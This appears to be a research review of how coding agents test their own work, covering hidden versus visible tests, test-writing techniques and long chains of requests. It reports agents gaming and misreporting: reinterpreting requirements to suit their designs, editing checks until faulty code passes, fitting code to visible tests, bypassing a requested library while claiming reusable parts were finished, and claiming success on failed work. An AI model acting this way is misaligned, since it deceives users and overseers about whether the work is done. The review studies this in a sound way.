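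Hidden tests in SWE-bench sometimes require behavior that the agent could not have known about. To check whether these hidden tests did the same, the first author took a random sample of 60 stages in which the agent's own tests passed but the hidden tests failed, and traced the first unmet expectation to its source. The specification stated it explicitly in 34 stages and implied it in 12. In the other 14, it followed from the code the agent started with. The agents therefore had the information, but their tests expected something else or left the case out.

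Some of these mistakes were simple. Of the 1,304 stages that failed, 228 failed because the agent's code did not compile with the hidden tests. Most of these had an interface error, such as a missing function or a parameter of the wrong type. About three-quarters of the missing names appeared in the current specification or an earlier one. If the agent uses the same wrong name in its code and its own test, the test passes. The agent could catch the error by copying the name from the specification into its test.

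An agent can also understand a criterion at first and then convince itself to disregard it. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes a task for cattrs, a Python library that converts dictionaries into typed objects. If some fields fail to convert, a new method has to repair them with new data "while preserving structured fields", meaning those that had already converted.

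DeepSeek V4 Flash first considered the correct design, which applied the new data only to the failed fields. It then chose one that kept the original error messages but let new data overwrite the good fields. In its reasoning it called this "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable", and it reinterpreted the requirement to match the design. The code failed two of 69 hidden tests. An agent that reinterprets a requirement this way will probably also write its own tests to match that interpretation.

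Wang and Zhang also found other justifications. The agent may decide that a case will never arise, that a weaker version of the requirement is good enough, or that one requirement takes priority over another. They also had GPT-5.6 Luna list the requirements, check its work against each one and fix any it had not met. The model solved 44.25% of 113 long programming tasks both with and without this review. Such a review does not help if the agent still accepts its own interpretation of the requirements.

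The agent scored higher, at 50.22%, when a message asked it to report where it had departed from the request before it wrote any code, and then to reconsider those choices. The message presented the report as advice to the project's maintainers, so the agent did not have to admit a mistake. Without that framing, a single run scored 43.4%, the same as the unassisted agent's first run.

Agents can also get wrong expectations from the code. *SpecGuardBench* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave agents one written requirement at a time, along with code meant to meet it, and asked for checks. The instructions told agents to treat the requirement, not the code, as the standard. The researchers ran the checks on a correct implementation, one that broke the requirement, and alternatives that still met it. The checks gave the correct result for every implementation in 45.0% to 62.9% of the 291 tasks,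 depending on the model.

Most of these agents had trouble deciding what to check as well as choosing inputs. When the researchers ran the checks on inputs known to expose the fault, Claude Opus 5's and DeepSeek V4 Pro's checks each still missed about three-quarters of the faults they had missed before, because they tested for the wrong thing or for too little. With suitable inputs, GPT-5.6 Sol's checks caught about two-thirds of the faults they had previously missed.

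The checks also rejected code that met the requirement in 15% to 27% of tasks. The alternative implementations met that requirement but broke a neighbouring requirement of the same feature. In a subset of 100 tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's checks rejected code that met the requirement in 21 tasks, but rejected the fully correct implementation in only 4. The other 17 rejections might be useful to a user who wants the whole feature to work.

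The clearest evidence comes from a second run on these 100 tasks, in which the agents saw the faulty implementation instead of the correct one:

| Model | All verdicts right, correct code shown | All verdicts right, faulty code shown | Fault detected, correct code shown | Fault detected, faulty code shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65% | 46% | 83% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 52% | 21% | 66% | 33% |
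| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 28% | 70% | 67% |
| GLM-5.3 | 68% | 39% | 75% | 44% |

The written requirement was the same in both runs, so the agents must have taken some of their expectations from the code. The problem could be worse in ordinary work, where the agent has usually written the code itself and may repeat any misreading of the requirement in the test.

The models differed in how they responded when their checks rejected the faulty code. Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 nearly always concluded that the checks were wrong and often changed the checks until the code passed, which explains why they detected far fewer faults. GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro nearly always concluded that the code was wrong, so they still detected most faults. But their checks contained unjustified requirements too, and rejected the correct implementation in 29% and 41% of tasks, respectively.

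## Experiments in which the agent can run the user's tests

An agent that turns a written criterion into a test can get the expected result wrong. A user can avoid this by supplying the test, so the agent only has to run it. Agents pass far more of the user's tests when they can run them, but passing may then be weaker evidence that the rest of the work is correct.

### Embedded software under four conditions

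In *Closed-Loop Evaluation of LLM Agents for Embedded Software Development* (García-Carrasco, García-Carrasco and colleagues, 2026), seven models wrote control programs for a simulated microcontroller. Each of the five tasks had a plain-language description. In the simplest task, the program must switch a pump on when the level in a tank falls below 30, switch it off above 80, and leave it unchanged in between. It must also switch the pump off if the sensor data is malformed or more than a second old. The hidden tests checked only requirements that the description stated.

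Each model attempted each task three times in each of four conditions, for a total of 420 runs:

| Condition | What the agent could do | Runs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | Submit once, without the supplied testing tools | 37 of 105 |
| Self-checking | Build, test and run its program, then submit once | 39 of 105 |
| Pass or fail | Resubmit, learning only whether the hidden tests had passed | 48 of 105 |
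| Detailed feedback | Resubmit, with details of what failed in the hidden tests | 56 of 105 |

Even in the last condition, the agents saw the results of the hidden tests and not the tests themselves.

The agents' own checks added only two passes, while feedback from the hidden tests added up to 17 more. Some of that gain may come from the extra attempts, since an agent that can resubmit until the tests pass will succeed more often even if it learns nothing from each failure. The same tests provided the feedback and decided the final result, so the figures can't show whether the programs improved in ways the tests did not cover.

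GPT-5.4 passed 13 of its 15 blind runs and had little room to improve. Detailed feedback helped some weaker models much more. With it, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B passed 10 runs, up from 4 with its own checks, and Qwen3.5-9B passed 7, up from 2. Testing more often did not make up for the lack of detailed feedback. In the self-checking condition, Qwen3.5-9B ran its own tests an average of 38.5 times per run and passed 2 runs, while GPT-5.4 averaged 2.6 times and passed 14.

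The study used only five tasks, which is too few to settle much. García-Carrasco and colleagues calculate that, with 15 runs per model in each condition, the study could reliably detect only differences in pass rate of roughly 44 to 49 percentage points or more. Pooling the models increases the number of runs but not the number of tasks. Even if feedback had helped on all five tasks, a sign test, which treats each task as a coin toss, would give p = 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The tasks are also all small controllers, so the results are weak evidence about other embedded software.

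### What supplied tests make possible

The gains can be larger when the agent sees the tests themselves. In *TDFlow*, Han, Maddikayala and colleagues (2025) gave a system built mainly on GPT-5 the normally hidden tests for SWE-bench Verified, including their source code. The system solved 94.3% of the tasks with these tests and 68.0% with tests written by Claude 4 Sonnet (69.8% in another passage of the paper).

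Much of this difference seems to come from the quality of the tests. The system solved 93.3% of tasks where every model-written test failed on the old code and passed on the developers' fix, though those tasks may have been easier. The hidden tests also reveal requirements that some issues omit, so part of the gain comes from information the agent would otherwise have had to guess. Han and colleagues manually checked 800 runs with supplied tests and found that the system had gamed the tests in only seven.

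Tests for older features help too. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, keeping the tests for earlier requests in the project raised GPT-5.6's and Claude Fable 5's success on new requests by 4 to 5 points. The old tests checked that existing behaviour still worked, and they also showed the agents names and conventions that the new requests relied on.

A thorough test suite can support work that nobody could review line by line. Bun, a program for running JavaScript, had 535,496 lines of Zig code. According to *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* (2026), up to 64 Claude agents translated it into Rust in 11 days, and the result passed the full existing test suite. The suite was written in TypeScript, so it could test either version, which Willison (2026) calls a crucial factor in the rewrite. A person also monitored the agents and corrected their workflow. Anthropic,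 which makes Claude, owns Bun, as Sumner (2026) discloses in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*.

### A near-perfect score without the requested library

Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026), in *Building to the Test*, looked at what agents deliver besides a passing score. They asked two agents, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, to take a React data table from Microsoft's Fluent UI and rebuild it in Angular, another web framework. Both agents ran in GitHub's Copilot CLI. The instructions required a library of reusable parts that other developers could put into their own pages, and ruled out "monolithic demos".

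The researchers had 222 tests that operate the table in a browser, for example by clicking a column heading and checking that the sort arrow moves there. A library displays nothing on its own, so the tests need a demonstration page that uses it. Each agent worked three times under each of three conditions:

- It had no access to the tests.
- It could run the tests, but the instructions called them a development aid and "not the goal" in effect.
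- It could run the tests under looser instructions, which told it to finish when the tests passed and it had covered what the task required.

Agents with access saw the name of each test and whether it passed, but never its code.

The researchers checked whether the demonstration page used the library for four features: row selection, sorting, column resizing and keyboard navigation. A script looked for the library code that controlled each feature and for any place where the page called that code. A feature bypassed the library if the page implemented the behaviour itself, whether or not the library had an unused version.

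| Access to the tests | Claude: tests passed | Claude: features bypassing the library | GPT-5.5: tests passed | GPT-5.5: features bypassing the library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 177, 165, 189 | 0, 0, 0 | 148, 166, 173 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Yes, with the warning | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 0, 0 | 221, 222, 161 | 3, 3, 0 |
| Yes, looser instructions | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 1, 3 | 222, 221, 221 | 3, 4, 3 |

Agents without access to the tests delivered real but unfinished libraries, with 33 to 74 of the tested behaviours missing or wrong. Of the 12 runs with access, 11 scored 221 or 222. The other, a GPT-5.5 run, never used the tests and produced an incomplete library much like those from the runs without access.

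In 7 of the 12 runs with access, at least one feature bypassed the library. In total, 20 of 48 features bypassed it. The library had unused code for 12 of these and no working implementation of the other 8. One GPT-5.5 run produced a single 1,758-line file and no library, although its final message listed reusable table parts as finished.

The researchers confirmed the audit with an ablation, disabling the library's code for a feature and rerunning that feature's tests. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 resizing tests still passed after they disabled the library's resizing code, which the page did not use. The same change to a Claude library that the page did use made 12 of the 29 tests fail. Disabling unused code changed no test results in any of the 12 cases, while fewer tests passed in all three comparison cases.

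The ablation shows that the tests never exercised the unused code. That code might still work, but a user can't tell from "222 passed" whether it does.

The contrast with the runs without test access is also weaker than it appears in the table. The agents in those runs built no demonstration page, so the researchers wrote pages that called each library, leaving no opportunity for a page to bypass the library. One of these libraries lacked code for keyboard navigation, and the researchers' page supplied some of that behaviour. Still, the missing implementations in the test-access runs, especially the run with no library, are failures of the delivered work.

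With access to the user's tests, the agents also stopped writing their own. Claude wrote 10 or 11 test files in each run without access, but neither agent wrote any in its six runs with access. The self-written tests were also inadequate, because they never tried the table as a user would. In one run, Claude considered testing in a browser, decided that its existing tests were enough, and missed 33 behaviours.

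Claude bypassed the library only under the looser instructions, so the warning may have helped. But with three runs per condition, the result could easily be due to chance, or to one of the other differences between the two sets of instructions. The study covers one task and leaves open how common the problem is.

### Visible and held-out tests

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured how far supplied tests can overstate the quality of a program. Their 30 systems-programming tasks range from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agent receives a specification and a set of visible tests, most of which cover one feature each. Held-out tests then combine those features in ways the specification requires. For a database, the visible tests might join tables, group rows and filter groups separately, while a held-out test does all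 three in one query. The measure is

gap = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate.

Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gap grew with the length of the program. The gap's 90th percentile, which one run in ten exceeds, rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. That is a rise of about 50 points from the shortest task (1,500 lines) to the longest (110,000 lines). The largest gap was 21 points on programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points on programs over 25,000. The fit has an R² of 0.21, so length is a poor predictor of the gap in any single run.

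Models with higher scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, tended to have smaller gaps, but even the strongest models had gaps. Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, had gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points with each of three strategies for searching for a better program. More search steps did not reliably close the gap and sometimes widened it.

One program passed 97% of the visible tests by memorising answers, but such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, the agent wrote features separately and they did not work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, partly because its grouping code could not find columns from a joined table.

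The paper calls the entire gap "reward hacking", which is too broad. Combining features is harder than implementing them one at a time, so a programmer who didn't try to exploit the tests could also produce a gap. Running the same agents without visible tests would help separate overfitting from ordinary errors, but the agents had visible tests in every experiment.

*AgentSWE* (2026), in which agents build or improve other agents, offers clearer evidence of overfitting. In one example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro made an agent sort tasks by keyword and follow prepared instructions for the categories in the visible cases. The agent's score rose by 59.4 points on those cases and fell by 15.1 points on held-out ones. The fall is measured against the starting agent's score on the same held-out cases, so it can't be explained by those cases being harder. Agents fitted their work to the visible cases in 14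 of 25 runs that optimised an existing agent, and in 13 of the 33 editing runs that delivered an agent.

The gap persists in newer models. In *OWE-Bench*, Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, on long engineering tasks such as speeding up a database or designing an aircraft. On the 21 tasks that allow the comparison, solutions scored on average 18 points higher on the cases provided to the agent than on hidden ones. One in seven software attempts passed every provided check but scored zero on the hidden workloads.

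Scores on the provided and hidden cases differed much more when the provided cases were less representative of the hidden ones. The average gap was 10.6 points where both sets came from the same kind of source and 23.8 points where they differed by design, although two tasks account for most of the higher figure. When Cole and colleagues asked the models to forecast both scores from the logs of their runs, the models predicted an average gap of only 5.5 points.

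### Passing the tests and serving their purpose

A test checks only particular examples of what the user wants. Suppose the shop owner from the invented example supplies a test that requests a column called "colour" and expects an error. A program that rejects only "colour" would pass. The owner wanted an error for every unknown column, but the agent has no reason to provide that unless it also works from the written criterion.

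Unlike the tests in this example, the data-table library's tests were accurate and covered many behaviours. The agents reproduced those behaviours correctly, but often in the wrong place. The instructions required the code to be reusable by other developers, but no test checked this. An agent can therefore pass every test without exploiting an error in any of them, and still fail to meet a stated requirement.

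A large test suite can also omit a whole kind of requirement. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues examined a 186,000-line C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision. The compiler passed a standard suite of more than 900 programs, which checks that valid programs run correctly but not that the compiler rejects invalid ones. On *SpecBench*, it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Nearly all the difference came from invalid programs that it should have rejected, such as one with a `break` statement outside any loop.

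### Better tests and withheld tests

Better tests can prevent a shortcut when the user can foresee it and test for it. For the data table, a demonstration page that imported the library would have made the agents' private copies useless.

*SpecBench* tried a more general version by adding feature combinations to the visible tests. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task, rose by 25 points on the C compiler task, and barely changed on several others. The authors conclude that better tests help when an agent can do the work but lacks the right signal. This is hard to judge from the gap, however, because harder visible tests can shrink it by lowering the visible score without improving the program.

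A user can instead withhold some tests from the agent. The software company StrongDM says it stored user scenarios outside the codebase after its agents began to pass narrow tests with code that just returned "true". This prevents an agent from rewriting the scenarios or fitting its code to them directly, but StrongDM's account is not a controlled comparison.

Held-out tests are better at exposing overfitting than at preventing it. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), agents were told that a held-out set existed and that memorised answers would not transfer, then tuned a program on visible data. In all five runs, error was still about 1.6 to 13 times as high on the held-out data as on the visible data. Held-out tests may also not be the best way to detect test gaming. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found that a language-model judge was highly effective at detecting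 clear cases, and that held-out tests improved detection only slightly.

Withheld tests also stop being an independent check if the user keeps reporting the results to the agent. In the embedded software study, agents could revise a program after each result until it passed, so the hidden tests gradually became targets. A user who wants an independent final check needs to reserve some tests for the end and replace them if the agent gets another attempt.

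The visible tests are still useful for choosing between attempts. In *OWE-Bench*, choosing whichever of eight attempts scored highest on the visible tests raised the hidden-test score by 6.4 points over choosing at random, about half the gain from always choosing the attempt with the highest hidden-test score. However, the visible-test scores greatly overstated how well the chosen attempt would perform.

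Even tests that the agent never sees can miss errors. Patches written from a supplied English specification, for example, passed the hidden tests and then failed an audit. Some requirements need a different kind of check. In the data table study, researchers found the unused libraries by tracing which code the page called, after the browser tests had passed.

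## Experiments with instructions on how to test

Writing a full set of tests takes time, so a user may prefer to tell the agent how to check its work, for example by using test-driven development. When Chen and colleagues asked for more or fewer test files, the number of solved tasks hardly changed. Naming a technique might work better because it calls for a particular kind of test.

### Thirty sets of instructions for one program

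A software engineer tried this on a large scale and described the results in a September 2026 blog post. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex, had to write a decompressor in Rust for Zstd, a widely used compression format, working from the format's published standard. Hidden tests checked whether the program was correct.

The engineer compared 26 prompts. One contained no advice on testing, most of the others named a technique or a tool, and one was a joke, "Make no mistakes". In four other conditions, the agent could open a longer instruction file, known as a skill. Each of the 30 conditions had 80 runs at medium reasoning effort and 80 at a higher setting, about 4,800 runs in total. Each condition's score was the share of runs in which the program passed every hidden test.

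No instruction clearly beat the prompt without advice, which came ninth out of 30. "Make no mistakes" came sixth, although the engineer found no difference in how the agents behaved, so small gaps in the ranking mean little. If a prompt's true success rate is 50%, the rate observed in 80 runs can easily be 11 percentage points too high or too low. With 29 alternatives, a few would probably beat the prompt without advice by luck even if none helped.

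### What the agents did with each technique

In test-driven development, a programmer writes a small test, runs it to see it fail, writes just enough code to make it pass, and repeats. *TDD inside the agent loop* distinguishes versions in which a person writes or reviews the tests from one in which the agent does everything, as in this experiment. The agents wrote about twice as many tests as usual. In 67 of 160 runs they had a failing test before they wrote much code, compared with none under the plain prompt. But they rarely followed the short cycle, and their programs scored below average. The technique also did poorly on a second task, which used the standard for the IMAP email protocol.

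In property-based testing, the tester states a rule that must hold for every input, and a library generates inputs that might break it. For the shop's export, the rule could be that reading the file back always returns the original customer numbers. When the library finds an input that breaks the rule, it looks for a simpler one that also does. In 63 of the 160 runs with the QuickCheck library, the agents checked only one property. They benefited somewhat more from another library, Proptest, and the two conditions in which they used it ranked second and third.

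Fuzzing means running a program on many random or altered inputs to find crashes and wrong results. The agents mostly used random bytes, which are almost never valid Zstd data. The program rejected them at once, so most of the decompression code never ran. In 10 of 160 runs, the agent generated inputs with random content in a valid format, and it found real bugs in half of those runs.

Formal proofs helped the agents little. Agents using Verus, a tool for proving properties of Rust code, proved nothing about the code they had written. One proof assumed that three numbers were positive and no larger than a given limit, then concluded the same thing, which holds whatever the program does. Agents using Lean mostly proved arithmetic facts that had little to do with the likely bugs. Kani, which can check the Rust code itself, led the agent to find and fix a non-trivial bug in one run out of 160.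 Agents in all these conditions relied on ordinary tests for most of their checking.

### Test inputs that hide the mistake

Many of those ordinary tests used inputs on which a wrong program gives the right answer. Zstd can split compressed data into four streams and use a table to locate each one. A program that mixes up the streams produces scrambled output, but agents often tested this feature with four identical streams, so mixing them up would not change the output.

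Agents told to use Verus tested the feature in 89 of 160 runs, the same number as agents given no advice. However, they more often chose easy test data or expected the wrong result, and their programs failed the hidden test more often. Programs written by agents told to use test-driven development also failed it more often, even though those agents wrote more tests of the general case. The engineer could not explain why either instruction would lead to worse tests, and the difference may be due to chance.

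Zstd also stores some data in reverse order. Several agents tested this with a palindrome, which reads the same in both directions, so a program that didn't reverse the data still passed.

An arithmetic error shows the same problem in numbers. The standard calls for

byte1 + (byte2 << 8) + 0x7F00,

where `<< 8` multiplies by 256. Many agents replaced the second plus sign with a bitwise OR, which combines the binary digits without carrying. The two formulas agree whenever byte2 is 0. If byte1 is 0 and byte2 is 1, the correct result is 32,768, but the faulty formula gives 32,512. Some agents used an automatic solver to prove properties of this calculation and still wrote the faulty version.

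### An instruction file about likely mistakes

The engineer's own instruction file, written in about two minutes, addressed this problem. Before writing any code, the agent had to name likely mistakes and alternative readings of the standard, then find an input on which they would give different results. The engineer recommended asymmetric data and values on both sides of a boundary, and also told the agent to aim random inputs at interesting parts of the code. For risky parts, the agent had to rederive the expected results in a fresh context, without reusing the program's functions.

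This file scored highest of the 30 conditions, but the agents almost never did the fresh derivation, so the result doesn't show whether that step is useful. In one run that did include it, the agent correctly identified the reversed data as a risk, but then tested with a palindrome and missed the error. The random tests improved, though the engineer still judged them worse than a person's.

The other three files were public, and agents did not always read them. They opened one, by the security company Trail of Bits, in only 108 of 160 runs. That file recommends Proptest but requires agents to get approval before adding a library, and nobody was there to give it.

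Agents with access to a file that recommends test-driven development, from a popular collection called ECC, scored nearly as well as agents given no advice. But all 16 agents that never opened the file or opened it late wrote correct programs, while those that read it early did worse. The file may therefore have done harm that the average score doesn't show, though the agents chose when to read it, so other differences between the runs may explain the result.

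The experiment covers one model and essentially one task. Zstd has an unusually exact standard, and much of the work is bit manipulation, so a different instruction might be most useful for a web application. The agents also worked without human feedback. In the engineer's experience, a few sentences of feedback on the first tests usually improve the testing a great deal, but the experiment did not measure this.

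### Guidance for agents that write proofs

Zhai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents*, tested much more specific guidance. They used K, a system for defining a programming language by stating how each instruction changes a program's state. The agent received a short program and a language definition, and had to write a formal claim that K could prove about the program's result. Some definitions changed the meaning of familiar symbols, so that a minus sign added two numbers. Separate checks rejected claims that left out required inputs or added forbidden rules.

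The guidance, which the researchers call a kit, came from experts who had diagnosed earlier failures. Each procedure describes when it applies and what evidence the agent should produce. For example, a proof about a loop needs an invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass. If the invariant doesn't match the state that K reaches, the agent has to compare the invariant with the remaining code and the variables' values before changing the mathematics. In other procedures, the agent has to cover the full range of inputs and justify any helper rule that replaces part of the program's execution.

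In the first comparison, GPT-5.6 Luna made 372 attempts without the kit and 372 with it. Accepted attempts rose from 270 to 312 overall, and from 43 to 73 of 108 on the harder programs.

Part of this gain may have come from clearer rules. The prompt without the kit did not list every forbidden feature, and 28 attempts without the kit added forbidden material, compared with none with it. The prompt did ban the most important additions, so the kit may also have made agents follow the rules more carefully. Another 28 attempts without the kit ran out of time during the proof, compared with 4 with it. If all 56 had been accepted, the agents without the kit would have been ahead, 326 to 312. That assumption is extreme, but the result clearly depends on more than skill at writing proofs.

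The researchers then ran a stricter comparison on 31 programs, all with changed symbols. Every agent received the complete acceptance rules. One group also received general advice on planning and checking, and another received an equally long excerpt from the kit.

| Model | Rules only | Rules and general advice | Rules and kit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 15 of 31 | 15 of 31 | 19 of 31 |
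| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 17 of 31 | 18 of 31 | 16 of 31 |

Luna's gain over the rules alone was 12.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −9.7 to 35.5. In the first comparison, its gain on programs with changed symbols was 15.3 points. Luna therefore still had a gain over the stricter baseline, but 31 attempts per group are too few to confirm it. DeepSeek did slightly worse with the kit, perhaps because following it used up the budget. It reached its spending limit in 23 runs with the kit and 14 in each of the other groups.

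The kit's effect on individual programs was inconsistent. For one loop, Luna without the kit proved a claim only for inputs of zero or less, where the loop never runs. With the kit, it covered every input. For another program, the agent with the kit made the same mistake and the others avoided it. The separate check on inputs caught the error in both cases.

As with the Zstd files, agents left much of the guidance unread when they had to open it themselves. In 93 runs with a DeepSeek model, they opened the introductory file 86 times, the file on writing specifications 21 times and the file on proving them 7 times. The stricter comparison avoided this by putting the excerpt in the prompt.

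### Naming a technique and enforcing it

A harness can also enforce a technique by blocking further work until the agent passes a check. *Introducing Consort* (2026) distinguishes enforcement by persuasion, which relies on instructions the model may ignore, from controls that the agent cannot edit. *TDD Governance for Multi-Agent Code Generation via Prompt Engineering* (2026) describes one such control, a program that blocks code generation until a failing test exists. Even a workflow with formal stages may depend on persuasion. The one in *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) does, except for a list that restricts the reviewing agent to read-only tools.

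Instructions alone can backfire with smaller models. *TDAD* (2026) reports that telling a 30-billion-parameter model to use test-driven development raised the rate at which its changes broke existing tests from 6.08% to 9.94%. Showing the model which tests were at risk from its change counteracted this increase.

Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, tried both approaches with a model of the same size, Qwen3-Coder-30B, on SWE-bench Verified. A long prompt told the agent to assume its patch was wrong, work out the correct result from the issue instead of the code, and try to break the patch. The agent reviewed its patch up to three times per task, but 78% to 85% of the reviews changed no code. With these reviews, it solved 36.8% of the tasks, slightly fewer than the 37.8% it solved in a single attempt without review, and took more than four times as many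 steps.

In the enforced version, the harness ran the agent's own test twice, once with the patch and once without it. A test that passed both times earned no credit, and the harness abandoned that location in the code. Agents in *FeatureArc* seldom made this comparison with the old code on their own. The system solved 52.8% of the tasks. Making eight ordinary attempts per task and choosing one at the end solved 46.8% and used about twice as many steps.

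The enforced version also searched several locations and kinds of repair, so its lead over the review prompt does not measure enforcement alone. When the researchers removed only the run without the patch, the score fell by 5.4 points to 47.4%. That drop is a better estimate of what the run contributed, including its use in deciding which locations to abandon.

In *From Runnable Code to Shippable Applications*, Liang, Wan and colleagues (2026) had agents build 20 web applications and found that stricter enforcement of testing was not always better. Every agent received the acceptance tests described in words. In three of the four conditions, a second agent could also carry out the tests in a browser and report failures. In one of these three, the developing agent decided when to test. In the other two, the harness made it test either after building the whole application or after each feature.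 The score gave half credit for partial passes.

| Developer and tester | No browser testing | Agent decides | After the whole application | After each feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67.8% | 91.5% | 83.2% | 84.6% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 65.1% | 87.3% | 80.9% | 86.6% |
| Qwen3.5 | 75.0% | 74.2% | 70.6% | 79.8% |
| Qwen3.5, with Sonnet as tester | 75.0% | 84.4% | 81.8% | 84.4% |

Sonnet scored highest when it decided when to test, and Qwen3.5 scored highest under the strictest control. The experiment used only 20 applications, so some of these differences may be due to chance. But replacing the tester clearly changed Qwen3.5's runs. As a tester, Qwen3.5 often failed to operate a page and reported this as a fault in the application. It reported failures in 56.2% of tests, compared with 21.3% for Sonnet. The harness allowed five attempts per feature, and false failures could use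 up all five, so the agent had to abandon 48.8% of features, compared with 12.1% when Sonnet was the tester.

The scores probably overstate the benefit of testing, because Sonnet was also the final judge and used the same tests that had guided development.

A rule that blocks progress can also miss errors if the condition it checks is too weak. Suppose a harness requires a failing test before the agent writes its Zstd program. A test with four identical streams fails at first because there is no program yet. It passes once the program exists, even if the program swaps the streams. To detect this weakness in the test, the harness could use mutation analysis. For instance, it could deliberately make the program swap two streams and require the test to fail.

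Mohsin and colleagues used mutation analysis in training, rewarding the agent for tests that failed on altered, incorrect versions of its patch. On 270 held-out issues, the agent solved 43.0%, up from 35.2%. Of the patches that its tests accepted, 41.7% were correct, up from 26.8%. The same training without the altered patches raised these figures only to 38.1% and 29.5%. More than half of the accepted patches were still wrong, although that share also depends on how many of the candidate patches were wrong to begin with.

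## What an outside verdict adds

Instructions can change how an agent tests, but the agent usually still decides whether its work is good enough. Researchers can measure the harm this does by adding an outside judge and seeing how much the results improve. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, by two researchers at Amazon, does this for long series of requests, in which any uncaught mistake stays in the code that the next request builds on.

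### Twenty requests in a row

The researchers' benchmark, BOBA-Bench, contains 280 chains of 20 requests each, drawn from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. Each request corresponds to a point where the developers changed the code and its tests together. A language model used the developers' tests to write a specification for each change, and these specifications average about 600 words. Models from three companies then had to agree that each specification contained everything a programmer would need to pass those tests.

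The agent receives one specification at a time, each in a new conversation, and works on the code from the previous one. It can run any tests it chooses before submitting. Hidden tests then check the code against the new specification and all the earlier ones, but the agent never learns the result, and the next specification follows whether or not the code passed. A chain is complete if the final code passes every hidden test, so an agent can still complete it by repairing an earlier mistake.

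Ten agents completed 51% of the chains on average. When they took the requests one at a time, they completed 95%. This contrast is less striking than it looks, because a long series gives an agent more chances to fail. An agent that succeeded on 95% of requests, independently of one another, would get through 20 without any failure in

0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

of chains. The agents actually did so in 39%. The low completion rate therefore doesn't show that one mistake leads to others.

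Some failures also weren't the agents' fault. Language models examined all 4,787 failed requests from each agent's first attempt at the chains and classified 795 (17%) as cases where a hidden test was stricter than the specification or contradicted it.

### Who wrote the code and whether it was right

An agent might struggle late in a chain of requests because agents write code that is hard to build on, or because the code contains mistakes. To separate these explanations, the researchers gave agents the same request on two versions of a project, one written by the developers and the other by the agent, which had retried each earlier request until its code passed. Both versions had passed all the hidden tests so far.

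The agents did almost as well on their own code. Their success rate was 1 percentage point lower on average, and the largest drop among 11 models was 3.6 points. The comparison leaves out requests that an agent could not get right even with retries, so it may somewhat favour the agents' code.

The researchers then let five models continue after a miss, meaning a request that the agent submitted as finished but that failed its hidden tests. They counted how often the next request failed its own tests, excluding inherited failures. For three of the models, they also ran the same requests on the developers' code.

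| What the next request starts from | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's code after a request that passed | 3.8% failed | 4.3% failed | 9.6% failed |
| Agent's code after a miss | 21.8% failed | 28.5% failed | 25.0% failed |
| Developers' code, same requests as after a miss | 13.1% failed | 13.5% failed | 5.6% failed |

Comparing the first two rows exaggerates the effect of a miss, because requests that follow a miss tend to be harder. The last two rows hold the request constant. There, starting from broken code multiplied the failure rate by 1.7 for Claude Fable 5, 2.1 for GPT-6 Astra and 4.5 for Kimi K3. The interval for Fable 5 includes the possibility of no effect, and the researchers ran Fable 5 and Kimi K3 with different settings on the developers' code. Still, the ordinary runs of all ten agents show the same pattern, with new failures in 6.6% of requests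 on clean code and 15.8% on code that already contained a failure.

It is less clear how one mistake leads to another. If the broken code were responsible, the effect should be smaller when the next request doesn't touch that code. For two of the three models the effect was larger, at 25.8 points for Fable 5 and 21.4 for GPT-6 Astra, although the intervals are wide. A miss may also be a sign that the agent has misunderstood something more general about the project.

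### Breaking what already worked

In 44% of the chains that went wrong, the first failure broke something that had worked before. Most of these failures (85%) broke behaviour that an earlier request in the same chain had added or changed. In 38.5% of first failures, all the tests for the new request passed and only older behaviour broke, so a user who tried just the new feature would have accepted the work.

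One example comes from cleo, a library for building command-line programs. Request 8 was for three decorators (labels a programmer attaches to a function), each of which had to register the function as a command when used alone. GPT-5.6 Sol implemented this correctly. Request 9 was to make the decorators work together on one function, and it did not mention using one alone.

Before editing, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for earlier behaviour to preserve. It found that the decorators had been "only just added in the latest commit", decided nobody could be relying on them yet, and redesigned them. It tested the combined form, which worked, but two of the decorators no longer registered a command when used alone.

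The agent had written that code itself, but in a conversation it could no longer see. Starting a new conversation for each request probably makes such mistakes more common. In earlier runs that kept one conversation open for the whole chain, Claude Fable 5 got all 20 requests right the first time in 65.7% of chains, compared with 36.4% when each request began a new conversation. The researchers warn against treating the two kinds of run as equivalent, so the difference is only a rough guide.

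### What agents did before a miss

The researchers compared 300 misses with 300 submissions that passed, using equal numbers from five models in the runs with one conversation per chain.

| What happened before submission | Misses | Submissions that passed |
|---|---|---|
| The agent ran tests | 99.7% | 98.7% |
| The last test run passed | 78.0% | 73.0% |
| The agent claimed success | 79.3% | 69.7% |

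A user reading these logs could hardly tell the misses from the correct work. The agents claimed success somewhat more often before a miss, but this difference comes mainly from Claude Fable 5.

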